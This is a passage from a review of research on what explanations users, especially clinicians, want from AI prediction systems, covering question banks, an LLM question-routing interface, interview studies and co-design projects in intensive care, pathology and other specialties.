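It is debatable whether a question about a button is an explanation need. Liao and colleagues considered some published usability guidelines relevant to explainability but left them out of the question bank because the guidelines did not say how to act on them. Sipos and colleagues reply that a need is still a need when nobody knows how to meet it. They are right, because the definition of an explanation need does not require that anyone be able to meet it. But an unclear button usually needs a better label, so a team that counts such questions as explanation needs should not expect an explanation algorithm to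 solve them.

In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), Sun, Agarwal and colleagues ran nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff at a large technology company. Participants saw code that an AI model had written, translated or completed, and wrote down what a programmer named Alex would want to know about the model. Their questions fell into 11 categories. The largest, with about 16% of questions, covered input, meaning what to type in, such as how specific a request must be to get good code. Users of decision support rarely ask this because the input is usually fixed. A sepsis model, for instance, reads the patient's record without anyone typing a request.

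Participants also asked about control, as they wanted to set preferences for the code. Lim and Dey had recorded such questions, but the question bank lacked them. Sun and colleagues added two categories, one for the system's limitations and one for its requirements and impact, such as whether a programmer may use it on a closed-source project.

"Why" and "why not" questions ranked only seventh, but they ranked at the top among the IBM designers. Much of the difference is probably because the participants were new to the tools. Most programmers had no experience with such tools in early 2022, so the participants were like people adopting a new system, and the IBM designers had said that questions about input and output belong to that stage. Programmers who now use coding models every day may ask a different mix of questions.

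The largest of these collections concerns household robots. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online, showed them short videos and written reports of robots doing chores, and asked what questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. Participants also rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers built their categories from the 1,893 usable questions, rather than from the bank or any other list, and ended up with 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

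The most common questions (21.4%) were about details of what the robot had done, such as the temperature at which it had cooked the food. "Why" questions made up 9.8% and had the second-lowest average importance, 3.58. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops something, made up 6.1% but had the highest average importance, 4.01. A developer who prioritized questions by how often people asked them would therefore have given low priority to the ones people considered most important.

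The low score for "why" questions depends partly on how the researchers defined the category. They put "How did the robot know the right time to feed the cat?", which many people would call a request for reasons, in a separate category about sources of knowledge, and that category scored significantly higher. "Why" questions also scored less than half a point below the highest-scoring category on a five-point scale, and no category averaged below 3.5.

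In this study, the way researchers prompted people also affected what they asked. Execution details made up 36% of the questions after a written report but only 16% after a video, which already showed most of those details. A clinician who sees a bare alert may likewise ask about facts that a fuller screen would have shown. The 76 people with little experience of robots devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details, compared with 15.7% for the 24 with more experience, who asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. None of the participants had lived with the robots, and Wachowiak and colleagues expect questions to change with repeated use.

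### Sorting the questions

The accuracy of counts like these depends on how well the remarks are sorted. Sipos and colleagues spent much of their discussion time distinguishing between the bank's questions. They often assigned the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They also found terms such as "data" and "parameters" too vague, since a parameter could be a setting that the user adjusts or one that the developer fixed. To address this, they wrote a definition and examples for every question, old and new, but had not yet tested whether other people understood them.

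Agreement between coders was better with fewer and broader categories. In Wachowiak's study, a second coder sorted 96 of the questions into the 12 main categories and agreed with the first on 79%. Sun and colleagues reached 93% on 71 items after discussing their codes. Some disagreements arose because the questions themselves were ambiguous. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" may be a question about the robot's abilities or about the forks. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest asking participants for an example of an answer that would satisfy them. That would also help to separate "why" from "why not", because the answer would show which alternative the person had in mind.

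For a design team, putting a user's question in the wrong category matters more when the two categories need different answers. If two questions about the model's general logic get mixed up, the same description will probably answer both. But a doctor who asks "why not" and gets the answer to "why" has received the wrong information.

### Language models that answer from the list

Language models now sort users' questions as they are asked. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the question bank into 11 functions that a language model can call. One returns the predictive model's output for a case. The other ten answer kinds of question derived from the bank, such as why not, what if, how well the predictive model performs, or what data it learned from. When a user types a question, the language model chooses a function and takes the details it needs, such as which case the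 user means, from the conversation. It prompts the user for any missing details, then puts the result into words. Separate software produces the predictions and explanations, and SimXAI leaves it unchanged.

The language model chose the right function for 86% of 462 single questions. It scored 92.5% and 96% in two tests on questions within long conversations, but these had only 40 and 31 questions. GPT-5.1 generated the long conversations, in some cases with the 11 functions in its instructions. The results show that the software can recognize questions that resemble the list, but they are little evidence of how many real users' questions the list would cover.

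The researchers also tested the system in a study with 30 participants. They took TalkToModel, an earlier program for asking questions about a predictive model, and replaced only the part that interprets questions and phrases answers. Participants completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns with the new version. Both versions used the same underlying explanations, so the gain came from matching questions to answers and handling the conversation better.

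The new part can also introduce errors. In a separate test, 6% to 9% of its answers did not faithfully convey the result the function had returned. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this test did not check whether the result was faithful to the predictive model, so a fluent answer could also be wrong because the function's result was wrong.

Questions outside the list are a further risk. Developers can add functions, but when the language model calls none of them, it answers from general knowledge. If a clinician asked whether an update had changed the sepsis threshold, and no function could retrieve the update history, the reply might have no connection to the actual software. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without records of what a robot did may likewise invent an answer. They therefore recommend using collections of questions to decide what a system should record.

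## Interviews with clinicians about what they want explained

A list of questions rarely includes people's reasons for asking, but an interviewer can ask about them. A nurse who asks why the software flagged a patient may be looking for an error, deciding what to do next, or preparing to defend her decision to a doctor, and each purpose calls for a different answer.

### An alarm the clinician did not expect

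For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital about prediction models their departments might one day use. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half were still in residency. The intensive care staff imagined a model that updates each patient's risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes and sounds an alarm for a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency staff imagined a triage model that gives a high-risk score to a patient who looks well. The researchers asked how the clinicians would check the output and what else they would want to know, then asked about particular kinds of explanation.

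The clinicians mainly saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions. They have to account to colleagues and patients for acting on an alarm or ignoring it, and they first have to convince themselves that the prediction makes sense.

This helps explain why clinicians repeatedly asked for feature importance. They wanted to compare the model's reasons with their own, especially when the two differed. A junior intensive care doctor was still willing to use an unexplained number, but would give it less weight than one whose meaning was clear. In the emergency department, the list of important features had a more practical use, because it could help staff decide what to check first. But Tonekaboni and colleagues note that highlighting a patient's age doesn't help if staff would take the same next steps at any age.

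The clinicians also wanted to know how certain the model was about each prediction, since a model that is accurate on average can still make serious errors about individual patients. They suggested reporting a result only when the model was very certain, because staff who receive too many alerts stop responding to them. Such a cutoff would also hide some correct warnings. It works only if the certainty scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of predictions with a score of 70% turn out to be right. Tonekaboni and colleagues considered calibration a major technical challenge for complex models.

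Intensive care staff wanted to see how the patient's condition had changed before the alarm. A list of current values does not show this. A systolic blood pressure of 95 is more worrying in a patient who was at 130 an hour ago than in one who has been at 95 all day. In 2019 few methods could explain predictions made from a series of measurements over time.

The setting mattered most for example-based explanations. The clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could be useful when a model helps to find a diagnosis, but found it unappealing under the time pressure of intensive or emergency care. They also pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways, so a developer has to decide what "similar" means. Some wanted to know which treatments similar patients had received and how those patients had fared, which is information about treatment that would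 be useful even without a model.

The evidence for this contrast is thin. Both scenarios involved an urgent warning and all ten clinicians worked in acute care, so they gave their views on diagnosis without being shown a diagnostic task. Tonekaboni and colleagues also conclude that counterfactual explanations would overload intensive care staff, but none of the interview questions they published mentions counterfactuals.

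### What clinicians want to know before they start

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) studied what doctors want to know when they are first introduced to an AI assistant. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons for a particular prediction. They compared the assistant to a colleague who gives a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade tumors severely can allow for it, and the participants wanted to be able to do the same with the software.

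In a follow-up, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021), the team sorted these requests into four groups:

- how well the assistant performs, including on tissue that people find difficult;
- what information it uses, such as whether it sees the patient's history;
- its medical point of view, meaning who graded the training examples and whether it leans toward higher or lower grades;
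- what its developers designed it to do, such as missing as few cancers as possible or raising few false alarms.

Some of these requests were hard to meet. Standard accuracy figures did not help the pathologists, because they did not know how often they made the same errors themselves. They wanted to know, for instance, how likely they were to be grading too high when they thought a case belonged in grade group 2. The team compared the model with unaided pathologists and found that the model was particularly good at telling group 1 from group 2. The team then advised users who were unsure between the two to consider the model's grade carefully if that grade was group 1. Pathologists also asked how the model handled crushed tissue. The team could not answer because nobody had labeled the slides for crushed tissue, so it added those labels later.

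Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the assistant. They agreed with specialists more often when they used it, and in a survey afterward they named the advice about groups 1 and 2 as the most useful part of the introduction. All of them had received the introduction, so the study cannot separate its effect on their grading from that of the predictions.

Later interviews found similar interests. For *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students. The participants also wanted background on the model, such as its training data. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians at Dutch specialist hospitals in 2024. She also interviewed eight people who develop or introduce AI for health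 care, because clinicians may not know everything they need to know.

The Dutch clinicians most wanted to judge whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. If nearly all of those patients had cancer at one stage of spread to the lymph nodes, a doctor treating a patient at a later stage would want to know. They also wanted to know whom the developers had left out, such as pregnant women. Mingels cites a tool for predicting the return of breast cancer after curative treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations when people used it to help choose the initial treatment.

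The clinicians had trouble with the usual performance measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the condition higher than a random patient who does not. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be a poor choice for a specific question. The AUC covers every possible alert threshold, but a hospital uses one and needs to know how many sick patients the model misses and how many healthy ones it flags at that threshold. The clinicians also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. Developers cannot answer that alone, because it depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with an unnecessary treatment.

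The two groups differed over how to prevent misuse. Some of the AI experts wanted the software to refuse to make predictions for patients outside its intended group, while some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves. One clinician said an age limit should be open to interpretation because some people in their sixties function like people over 80. This is a good reason for a doctor to use judgment about a treatment, but a weaker reason to override a model's limits. If the model takes age as an input but not frailty, it will treat a frail 65-year-old as an ordinary 65-year-old, even if the doctor has noticed the frailty.

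Mingels also showed the participants three descriptions of the same model: a Model Card, which is a summary for developers; a Model Facts sheet, which borrows from drug labels; and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use to report prediction models in journals. The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least. But Model Facts omitted the size and makeup of the training data, which they considered essential, so they recommended combining the formats and letting readers open more detail when they want it.

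### Slower decisions in intensive care

Tonekaboni's participants had minutes to respond to an alarm, but other decisions in intensive care take a day or more. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held two group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol, England. They used profiles of two invented patients as prompts, and much of the discussion was about when a patient is ready to leave the unit.

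The participants wanted a short summary first, with more detail a click away. They preferred trends to single readings, and one doctor suggested grouping a patient's problems by organ system, as the doctor already did when reading a chart. A nurse noted that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but abnormal for some patients. This is a problem for SHAP charts that use the average patient as the baseline, because the nurse was comparing the reading with what is normal for that kind of patient.

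Doctors also cared about wording. One would not trust software that repeatedly labeled a patient ready for discharge, but would have more confidence in a list of factors supporting discharge. Another was uncomfortable with software recommending any action, and worried that a list of three options would stop them from thinking of a fourth. Both wanted information they could use in their own reasoning, much as the Toronto clinicians wanted reasons they could compare with their own.

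Much of what the Bristol staff relied on, such as what they saw from the end of the patient's bed, was not in the electronic record. A delirious patient may have good numbers and still need constant attention, which an ordinary ward may be unable to give, especially on a weekend. Clark and colleagues recommend presenting explanations alongside such information. Designers who do this should keep the two apart on the screen. If the model never received information about the patient's behavior or the available staff, that information cannot be a reason for its prediction, and an explanation that included it would be unfaithful.

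### Comparing feature importance, counterfactuals and rules

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2026), in *Clinicians' voice*, interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice, surgery, obstetrics and psychology. In interviews of about 30 minutes, they showed each clinician three explanations based on made-up data on 200 intensive care patients. A model predicted whether a patient would die from five measurements, which the researchers called X1 to X5 so that the clinicians could not draw on medical knowledge. The explanations were a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual, and a set of weighted rules. Each rule that fits the patient adds its weight to either "dies" or "survives", and the larger total gives the prediction.

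The clinicians tended to prefer the bar chart because they could take it in at a glance. Some were already familiar with such charts and said this might have biased them. But they also suspected it was too simple, and one found it almost "not believable" for complex decisions.

Counterfactuals took longer to understand but seemed to offer more insight because they showed the effect of a change. It was unclear, though, whether a change that alters the prediction would help the patient. Another objection was that a counterfactual shifts attention from the actual patient to a different one, chosen from countless others for no obvious reason. Rules resembled the way doctors make decisions and gave a sense of control, but two interviewees thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot. Röber and colleagues conclude that feature importance may suit quick decisions, while rules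 and counterfactuals suit detailed analysis and audits.

The unnamed measurements limit this conclusion. The Toronto clinicians valued feature importance because they could check it against their own judgment, but nobody can check whether "X5" is a sensible reason to expect a patient to survive. The interviews therefore show which format is easiest to read but provide little evidence about which would help a doctor notice a mistake.

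One interviewee said that a doctor may trust a device and still feel uneasy about being responsible for a decision she did not reach herself. This is a reason to provide explanations even when the software is reliable. About a third of the interviewees, however, said that trust comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, as it does with laboratory equipment.

### Conflicting explanations and growing familiarity

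In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked whether clinicians mind when explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024, and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning score.

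The participants saw two patients, each with two explanations listing three factors. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm highest, but the second method did not list it. For the other, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The alert was correct in both cases.

The disagreement was not a major concern for the clinicians. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and be weighed with everything else they knew. Three added that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was up to the staff to work out what was wrong.

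This tolerance depended on the alerts being right, which a clinician cannot know when an alert arrives. When most alerts are false, as with the FDA-cleared sepsis system, two contradictory lists are a bigger problem. Rahman and colleagues did not test false alerts. Some participants had more reservations than the overall result suggests. The senior doctor who saw no problem in disagreement, for example, also said that information out of context could make them less certain.

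Twelve participants said they would trust the software more if its output fitted their own understanding of the patient. This is a natural way to judge a colleague, but it does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation can name the vital sign a doctor was already watching even though the prediction depended on something else.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most while people are deciding whether to trust a new tool, and less as they become familiar with it. This is a prediction, based partly on an existing theory that people first trust a tool because they expect it to be useful and later because they have found it useful. Eleven participants said their trust would depend on repeated use and consistent results. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, and no one had used an AI-driven decision support tool, so no one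 could report that their need for explanations had fallen over time. Eleven had used simpler decision support tools, and three still worked with paper charts.

Two participants said that the need for explanation depends on clinical experience, and a senior nurse thought that junior staff needed it more. Clinical experience is not the same as familiarity with the tool, since a senior doctor may be using a model for the first time. Only three of the 14 participants had less than ten years' experience, so the study offers little direct evidence of what junior staff want.

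The prediction is plausible when clinicians use explanations to decide whether to trust a tool in general. All ten clinicians in Toronto said they would keep using a model if it proved right about their own patients, and a good record may replace much of the need for explanation in that decision. A good record is less useful for judging a single surprising alert, and Rahman and colleagues themselves expect senior clinicians to turn to explanations mainly when an output differs from what they expected. A record can also go out of date if an update changes the model or the hospital starts to admit different patients.

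Ten participants wanted an explanation to include trends in vital signs or other data they could act on, and nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses. A senior nurse saw little value in listing length of stay as a factor, since staff already know that long stays bring more complications. Seven years earlier, Tonekaboni and colleagues had made nearly the same point about age.

### Limits of the interviews

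The participants' requests depended partly on what the interviewers showed them.

| Study | What participants responded to | What they mainly asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | An imagined warning that contradicted their own impression | The measurements behind it and how certain it was |
| Cai and colleagues | Predictions from a new assistant | Its strengths, weaknesses and tendencies |
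| Clark and colleagues | Profiles of two invented patients | Short summaries, trends and supporting factors |
| Mingels | Their own experience with AI, then three model descriptions | The training population, error rates and limits |
| Röber and colleagues | Three explanations of a made-up prediction | Quick visual formats, certainty and background on the model |
| Rahman and colleagues | Correct alerts with conflicting explanations | Accurate alerts, trends and the patient's history |

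Clinicians ask about the patient when they imagine an alarm and about the model's data when they read its documentation. This fits the IBM designers' view that users' questions depend on the point of use. It also means designers cannot compare these lists to learn whether clinicians care more about feature importance or training data. In the Dutch study, clinicians raised the origin of the data on their own, but their interest in how patients were distributed among groups became specific only when they saw it in the TRIPOD-AI example.

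The order of presentation can have a similar effect. Mingels showed the three descriptions in the same order each time. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) showed cardiovascular professionals a SHAP, a counterfactual and a rule-based explanation of one patient case, and varied which came first between interviews.

Most participants were also predicting how they would behave with a system they had never used. Interviews with users of deployed tools avoid part of this problem, and experiments can test whether people make better decisions when they get the explanations they asked for.

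The samples were small, and willing participants are unlikely to be typical. Mingels invited 26 clinicians and interviewed eight, and eight of those who declined said they had no time. People too busy for an interview may also be too busy for the layered detail that participants requested. Most of the Toronto clinicians knew about machine learning in medicine or took part in research on it, which may have made them more likely to ask for model-specific information. No consultants took part in the Bristol interviews, so the requests don't include the views of the most senior doctors.

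The number of publications can also exaggerate the evidence. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026) describes interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The interviewer, months and three model descriptions are the same as in Mingels's study, so treating the two papers as separate samples would probably count the same 16 people twice.

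## Co-design studies with clinicians

Co-design lets clinicians react to a draft explanation instead of having to imagine one. In most projects, the team studies the work the software will support, sketches screens, shows them to clinicians, revises the sketches and tests them again.

Designers can largely decide which explanations to include before they design a detailed screen. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, February 2026) describes the first round of a project on software that recommends ventilator settings, such as how much air to deliver per breath. The team first established who would use the software (resident physicians and intensive care nurses) and where (on a tablet beside the patient's ventilator). They then showed future users rough drawings of 17 kinds of explanation in a questionnaire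 and kept the five that users preferred. After that, they made a clickable mock-up with realistic patient data but little color, so that clinicians would comment on the content rather than the appearance.

The team did all this without choosing an algorithm. Changes are easy to make at that stage, but clinicians may approve an explanation that the eventual model cannot produce.

### Developers and clinicians in neurocritical care

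Patients who survive the bleeding when a weakened artery in the brain bursts may suffer further brain damage days later because part of the brain gets too little blood, a complication called delayed cerebral ischemia. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) follows a project at a 12-bed neurocritical care unit in Zurich to build software that predicts this complication up to 48 hours ahead.

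The study reports 112 participants, the sum of 95 doctors and nurses who filled in an initial questionnaire, six people in a focus group and 11 interviews. Most participants only answered the questionnaire, and only four were developers, including a product designer.

Before they had seen a prototype, the clinicians rated their intention to use the software at 6.4 out of 7 on average. In the focus group, a senior doctor said that when the software gave a high score, doctors would have only minutes to judge whether the score made sense and whether to order an emergency scan. The designers therefore made an overview that a doctor could read quickly, and put the details where people with more time could explore them.

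The overview showed a risk score averaged from two models. One used facts known at admission, such as the severity of the bleeding, and the other used laboratory results that changed during the stay. A SHAP bar chart explained the admission score. For the laboratory results, a heatmap showed how much each contributed to the risk over time, and clinicians could open graphs of the raw values below it.

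Seven clinicians then thought aloud while working with the prototype. From these sessions and four earlier interviews, Bienefeld and colleagues identified three differences in how the developers and clinicians thought.

The developers and clinicians disagreed about the purpose of an explanation. The developers thought that clinicians had to understand what the model was doing, so they had added SHAP values. The clinicians wanted to know whether the result was plausible for this patient. One senior doctor found the chart of admission facts sensible but had no use for the heatmap, explaining, "I am not a mathematician." The timeline showed a high risk on November 30, and the doctor wanted to know several things that SHAP values cannot show: what the staff had done that day, whether they had scanned the patient, whether the complication had actually occurred, and whether giving mannitol, a drug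 that lowers pressure inside the skull, would reduce the risk.

The developers and clinicians also relied on different evidence. The developers trusted the data because the model had selected the most predictive factors. The clinicians treated the prediction as one piece of information among several and gave more weight to the patient in front of them. One doctor said the software "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient," so it would miss that someone could no longer move an arm.

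The last difference was that the developers hoped machine learning would find unknown patterns, whereas the clinicians wanted the software to rely on what clinical studies had already established. A resident was satisfied to see that high scores on two standard severity scales had raised the predicted risk. But the screen showed that a high white blood cell count had also raised it. The resident knew of no link between white cells and the complication and wondered whether the correlation was random. A senior doctor had the same doubt about creatinine, a marker of kidney function, but added that if the software was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker.

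Finding out whether these patterns would hold for future patients would have required data from other patients, which no explanation of the model could replace. The resident was right to consider chance, because the developers had searched 60 candidate factors using data from only 143 patients at one hospital.

The design addressed only some of these differences. It included reference values from established clinical scales, and clinicians could add timelines of measurements that the model did not use, such as pupil reactions. The record system was closed to outside programs, so the team could not link the software to the full patient record and clinicians had to consult the two side by side. For future systems, Bienefeld and colleagues recommend letting staff enter findings from physical examinations and showing comparisons with similar patients. They also recommend training clinicians to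 recognize when to check a prediction against established knowledge and when to explore an unfamiliar one.

Letting clinicians answer the mannitol question by changing the model's inputs could have misled them. As with lactate in the sepsis example, entering a lower creatinine value would reduce the predicted risk without necessarily reducing the real one. Bienefeld and colleagues therefore want models to represent causes before clinicians use them to answer such questions.

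Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that judging a prediction by its plausibility has a drawback, because people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. They cite a hospital where clinicians trusted sepsis alerts only once symptoms had appeared, so the alerts had to be deliberately delayed and lost much of their value as early warnings.

### Five projects in other specialties

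The other projects differ in how far they got. Three revised or planned to revise an actual screen, and two produced advice for designers.

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) bases an explanation's content and presentation on who needs it, when and where they need it, and why. The paper applies this framework to a model that predicts, 24 hours ahead, whether a child in intensive care will die in the hospital. In 2019, 21 nurses and doctors at a Pittsburgh children's hospital reviewed five prototypes in three focus groups. All five used SHAP values but differed in layout, whether they grouped related measurements, and whether they gave risks as odds or percentages.

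The clinicians preferred percentages and wanted related measurements combined, so that everything about blood pressure appeared as one item. They asked for plainer wording, so the factor "Cr change from min > 0.35" became a statement that creatinine had risen since its lowest value. They also wanted the average risk displayed prominently, because a 40% risk of death is more alarming when the average is 2%. Graphs of the raw measurements helped them spot errors and see what was normal for each child.

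Nurses preferred a simple, fixed display with information they could act on or use to justify calling a doctor, while doctors wanted to explore the data in more detail. The final design shows the predicted and average risks at the top, with a SHAP chart of grouped measurements below. Users can open individual values and graphs from the chart.

Clinicians had asked for the trend in predicted risk and a list of treatments, but Barda and colleagues included neither. They left out the trend because they were designing for a single prediction, and the treatments because they assumed the patient's record would show them nearby. The clinicians' example suggests that treatments belong close to the explanation. A low score on a coma scale raises the predicted risk of death, but it means little if the child is sedated.

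Jung's team showed its mock-up for mechanical ventilation to four physicians and four nurses at a German university hospital. The main screen gave a recommendation, with a traffic light showing how certain the software was and a warning if an input value looked highly unusual. Another screen listed the available inputs, their importance and an if-then rule that approximated the model's reasoning.

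Both groups liked the main screen. The physicians also found most of the additional screen useful, but the nurses doubted they would open it. For the list of inputs, the physicians chose the version that showed every value and the time of measurement, while the nurses chose the one that showed only which inputs were available. The physicians suggested renaming the "outlier warning" an "input warning" because a clinician might think "outlier" meant an abnormal patient. The nurses wanted to be able to correct wrong values.

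All four physicians rejected the rule. They feared that it would make the model look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff might learn unvalidated ventilation rules. The physicians in Röber's interviews were more open to rules because these resemble how doctors make decisions. That resemblance may make an approximate rule risky here, because a trainee could apply it to another patient without the software.

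Profession alone may not explain the gap between the nurses and the physicians. The physicians had already helped with the project, but the nurses were new to it and had little or no experience with AI decision support.

*Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) reports on a project involving a model that predicts a patient's next diagnoses from past ones. To explain a prediction, the software creates artificial patients similar to the real one, runs the model on them, and fits a small decision tree to its predictions. The path through the tree that matches the real patient becomes a rule.

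The rules were unreadable at first. The software represents each past diagnosis by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for recent visits, so a rule might require a number above 0.375 for coronary artery disease. The team converts this into a sentence saying that the patient received the diagnosis at least once in the last two visits. The conversion replaces the threshold with 0.25, which makes the readable rule slightly looser and a little less faithful than the original. For example, a patient who received the diagnosis only at the second-to-last visit has the value 0.25, and so fits the sentence but not the original rule.

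The first screen also had a chart with a dot for every diagnosis at every visit, with colors marking the relevant ones. The team tested it online with 41 health workers, mostly nurses and doctors. Participants estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack, saw the software's prediction, and could then revise their estimate. They did this for one patient with an explanation and for another without. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the software's advice:

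weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

Here I is the initial estimate, F the final one and A the software's advice. A heart attack prediction counts as 100%, so someone who moves from 40% to 60% after seeing one scores 20/60, or 0.33. The median score was 0.33 with explanations and 0.12 without.

The team used only patients for whom the prediction was correct, so moving closer to it was always an improvement. The test therefore could not detect overreliance, where people move toward a wrong prediction. People also did not report significantly more trust in the version with explanations, or a stronger intention to use it.

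Participants' comments were more useful for the redesign. Many found the screen crowded and the diagnosis codes confusing, and some said the explanation had slowed them down. They wanted plain sentences, the time between visits, and information about the software's reliability. The new version starts with a list of patients and their risks. On request, it shows a one-sentence explanation, then the relevant diagnoses, then the full history. The codes appear only when the user points at a diagnosis. None of the steps Panigutti and colleagues describe includes the reliability information participants requested.

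**Gynecology.** *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians* (Schor, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) used the example of a model that outlines ovarian cancer on CT scans, which hospitals were not yet using. Fifteen gynecologists in the Netherlands and the UK took part in a workshop, an interview or both. In the workshop, four teams grouped 28 cards, each with a published recommendation for making AI understandable, and then arranged the groups on a wall by importance and by when users need the information.

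Two of the four teams put 11 of the cards among the less relevant ones. The group placed the "why," meaning the reasons for using the tool at all, above everything else. In the XAI Question Bank, "why" instead refers to a particular output. The group also added a category missing from the cards, covering evidence of benefit, side effects and patient outcomes. One gynecologist imagined a screen that explains a lot at first and, after about ten uses, shrinks to a small, clickable question mark. This matches the prediction by Rahman and colleagues that people need fewer explanations as they get used to a tool.

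The interviews with five gynecologists who had missed the workshop only weakly confirm its results, because the researchers showed them the workshop's map and asked them to comment on it. The gynecologists' priorities also fit a tool that no hospital has adopted yet.

For a master's thesis, *Clearing the Air*, Oltmans (2023) worked with staff at a Rotterdam hospital who treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a chronic disease that scars the lungs. Oltmans began by observing in the clinic and analyzing patients' posts on an online forum. Because staff knew little about existing explanation methods, Oltmans then used a mock system in a design session to get them thinking about explanations. The system sorted patients' messages by topic and showed the phrases behind each classification. Oltmans later showed interviewees six made-up visualizations.

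The staff wanted visualizations suited to the task, control over the level of detail, and software that reasons like a doctor and behaves like a colleague. An explanation that makes the model seem to reason like a doctor is unfaithful if the model reasons differently.

### Contents that recur

The table sets these projects beside the one in Zurich.

| Project | Participants | Task | First version | What clinicians changed or requested | Resulting content |
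|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bienefeld and colleagues | 95 surveyed, six in a focus group, 11 interviews | Predicting delayed cerebral ischemia | Risk scores, SHAP chart and heatmap, raw values | Treatments, examination findings, established risk factors | Quick overview with details on demand; other requests left for future systems |
| Barda and colleagues | 21 nurses and doctors | Predicting death in pediatric intensive care | Five SHAP displays | Percentages, grouped measurements, average risk, plain wording | Both risks, grouped SHAP chart, raw values and graphs |
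| Jung | Four physicians, four nurses | Choosing ventilator settings | Certainty and input warning; inputs, importance and rule on a further screen | Less detail for nurses, no rule | Two levels, with simpler default views planned |
| Panigutti and colleagues | 41 health workers | Forecasting a heart attack | Rule in words with codes, chart of all diagnoses | Less on screen, fewer codes, reliability information | Risk, then a sentence, then diagnoses, then full history |
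| Schor and colleagues | 15 gynecologists | Finding ovarian cancer on CT scans | 28 published recommendations | Purpose first, evidence of benefit | Map of what to tell users and when |
| Oltmans | Lung specialists and nurses | Caring for patients with scarred lungs | Sorted messages with supporting phrases | Suitable visuals, choice of detail | Advice for designers |

All four projects that designed a screen ended up with a brief summary and more detail on request. Three also let clinicians see the measurements behind the prediction, and the fourth shows past diagnoses, its model's only input. All four show which inputs mattered, though the nurses in Jung's study doubted they would use that information.

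Other explanation contents are specific to one task. Clinicians need the average risk as a point of comparison for a predicted risk of death. For ventilation, a warning about unusual inputs matters because a wrong measurement could lead staff to change the settings. The forecasting project kept the if-then rule, as a sentence about one patient's history, but the ventilation project dropped it because staff might have mistaken it for medical guidance.

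The four findings in favor of layered screens are not independent. Jung's team took the two-level structure partly from published design recommendations and the heatmap idea from the Zurich project. The physicians in Jung's study thought the heatmap suitable for research but not for daily work. Designers who read the same literature tend to show clinicians similar first versions. Still, the clinicians rejected several common designs, so their approval of layering is some evidence in its favor.

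### When asking clinicians did not work

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which developers learned what clinicians needed mainly by watching them. The study, presented at a software engineering conference in 2026, followed the development team and three clinicians in Trondheim, Norway, for 18 months. The team's model estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage, from a three-minute video of the baby moving. Specialists can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one or two years old, and they describe their early judgments partly as a gut feeling.

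The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups. They had little experience with AI and were busy with real patients. An earlier comparison had found interviews more efficient than focus groups or surveys for this purpose, but it had not included observation. Clinicians in Toronto had answered such questions readily, perhaps because most already knew about machine learning in medicine.

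The team then installed the software without explanations, hoping that clinicians would ask for what was missing. The clinic's head allowed tests on ten babies, and the team recruited nine. Staff could see a prediction only after they had decided on the baby's further treatment.

The software predicted a 1% risk for the first baby, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked any questions. It also predicted 1% for the second baby, but the clinicians were slightly worried and had planned another examination. The specialist asked to see what the model had seen in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike."

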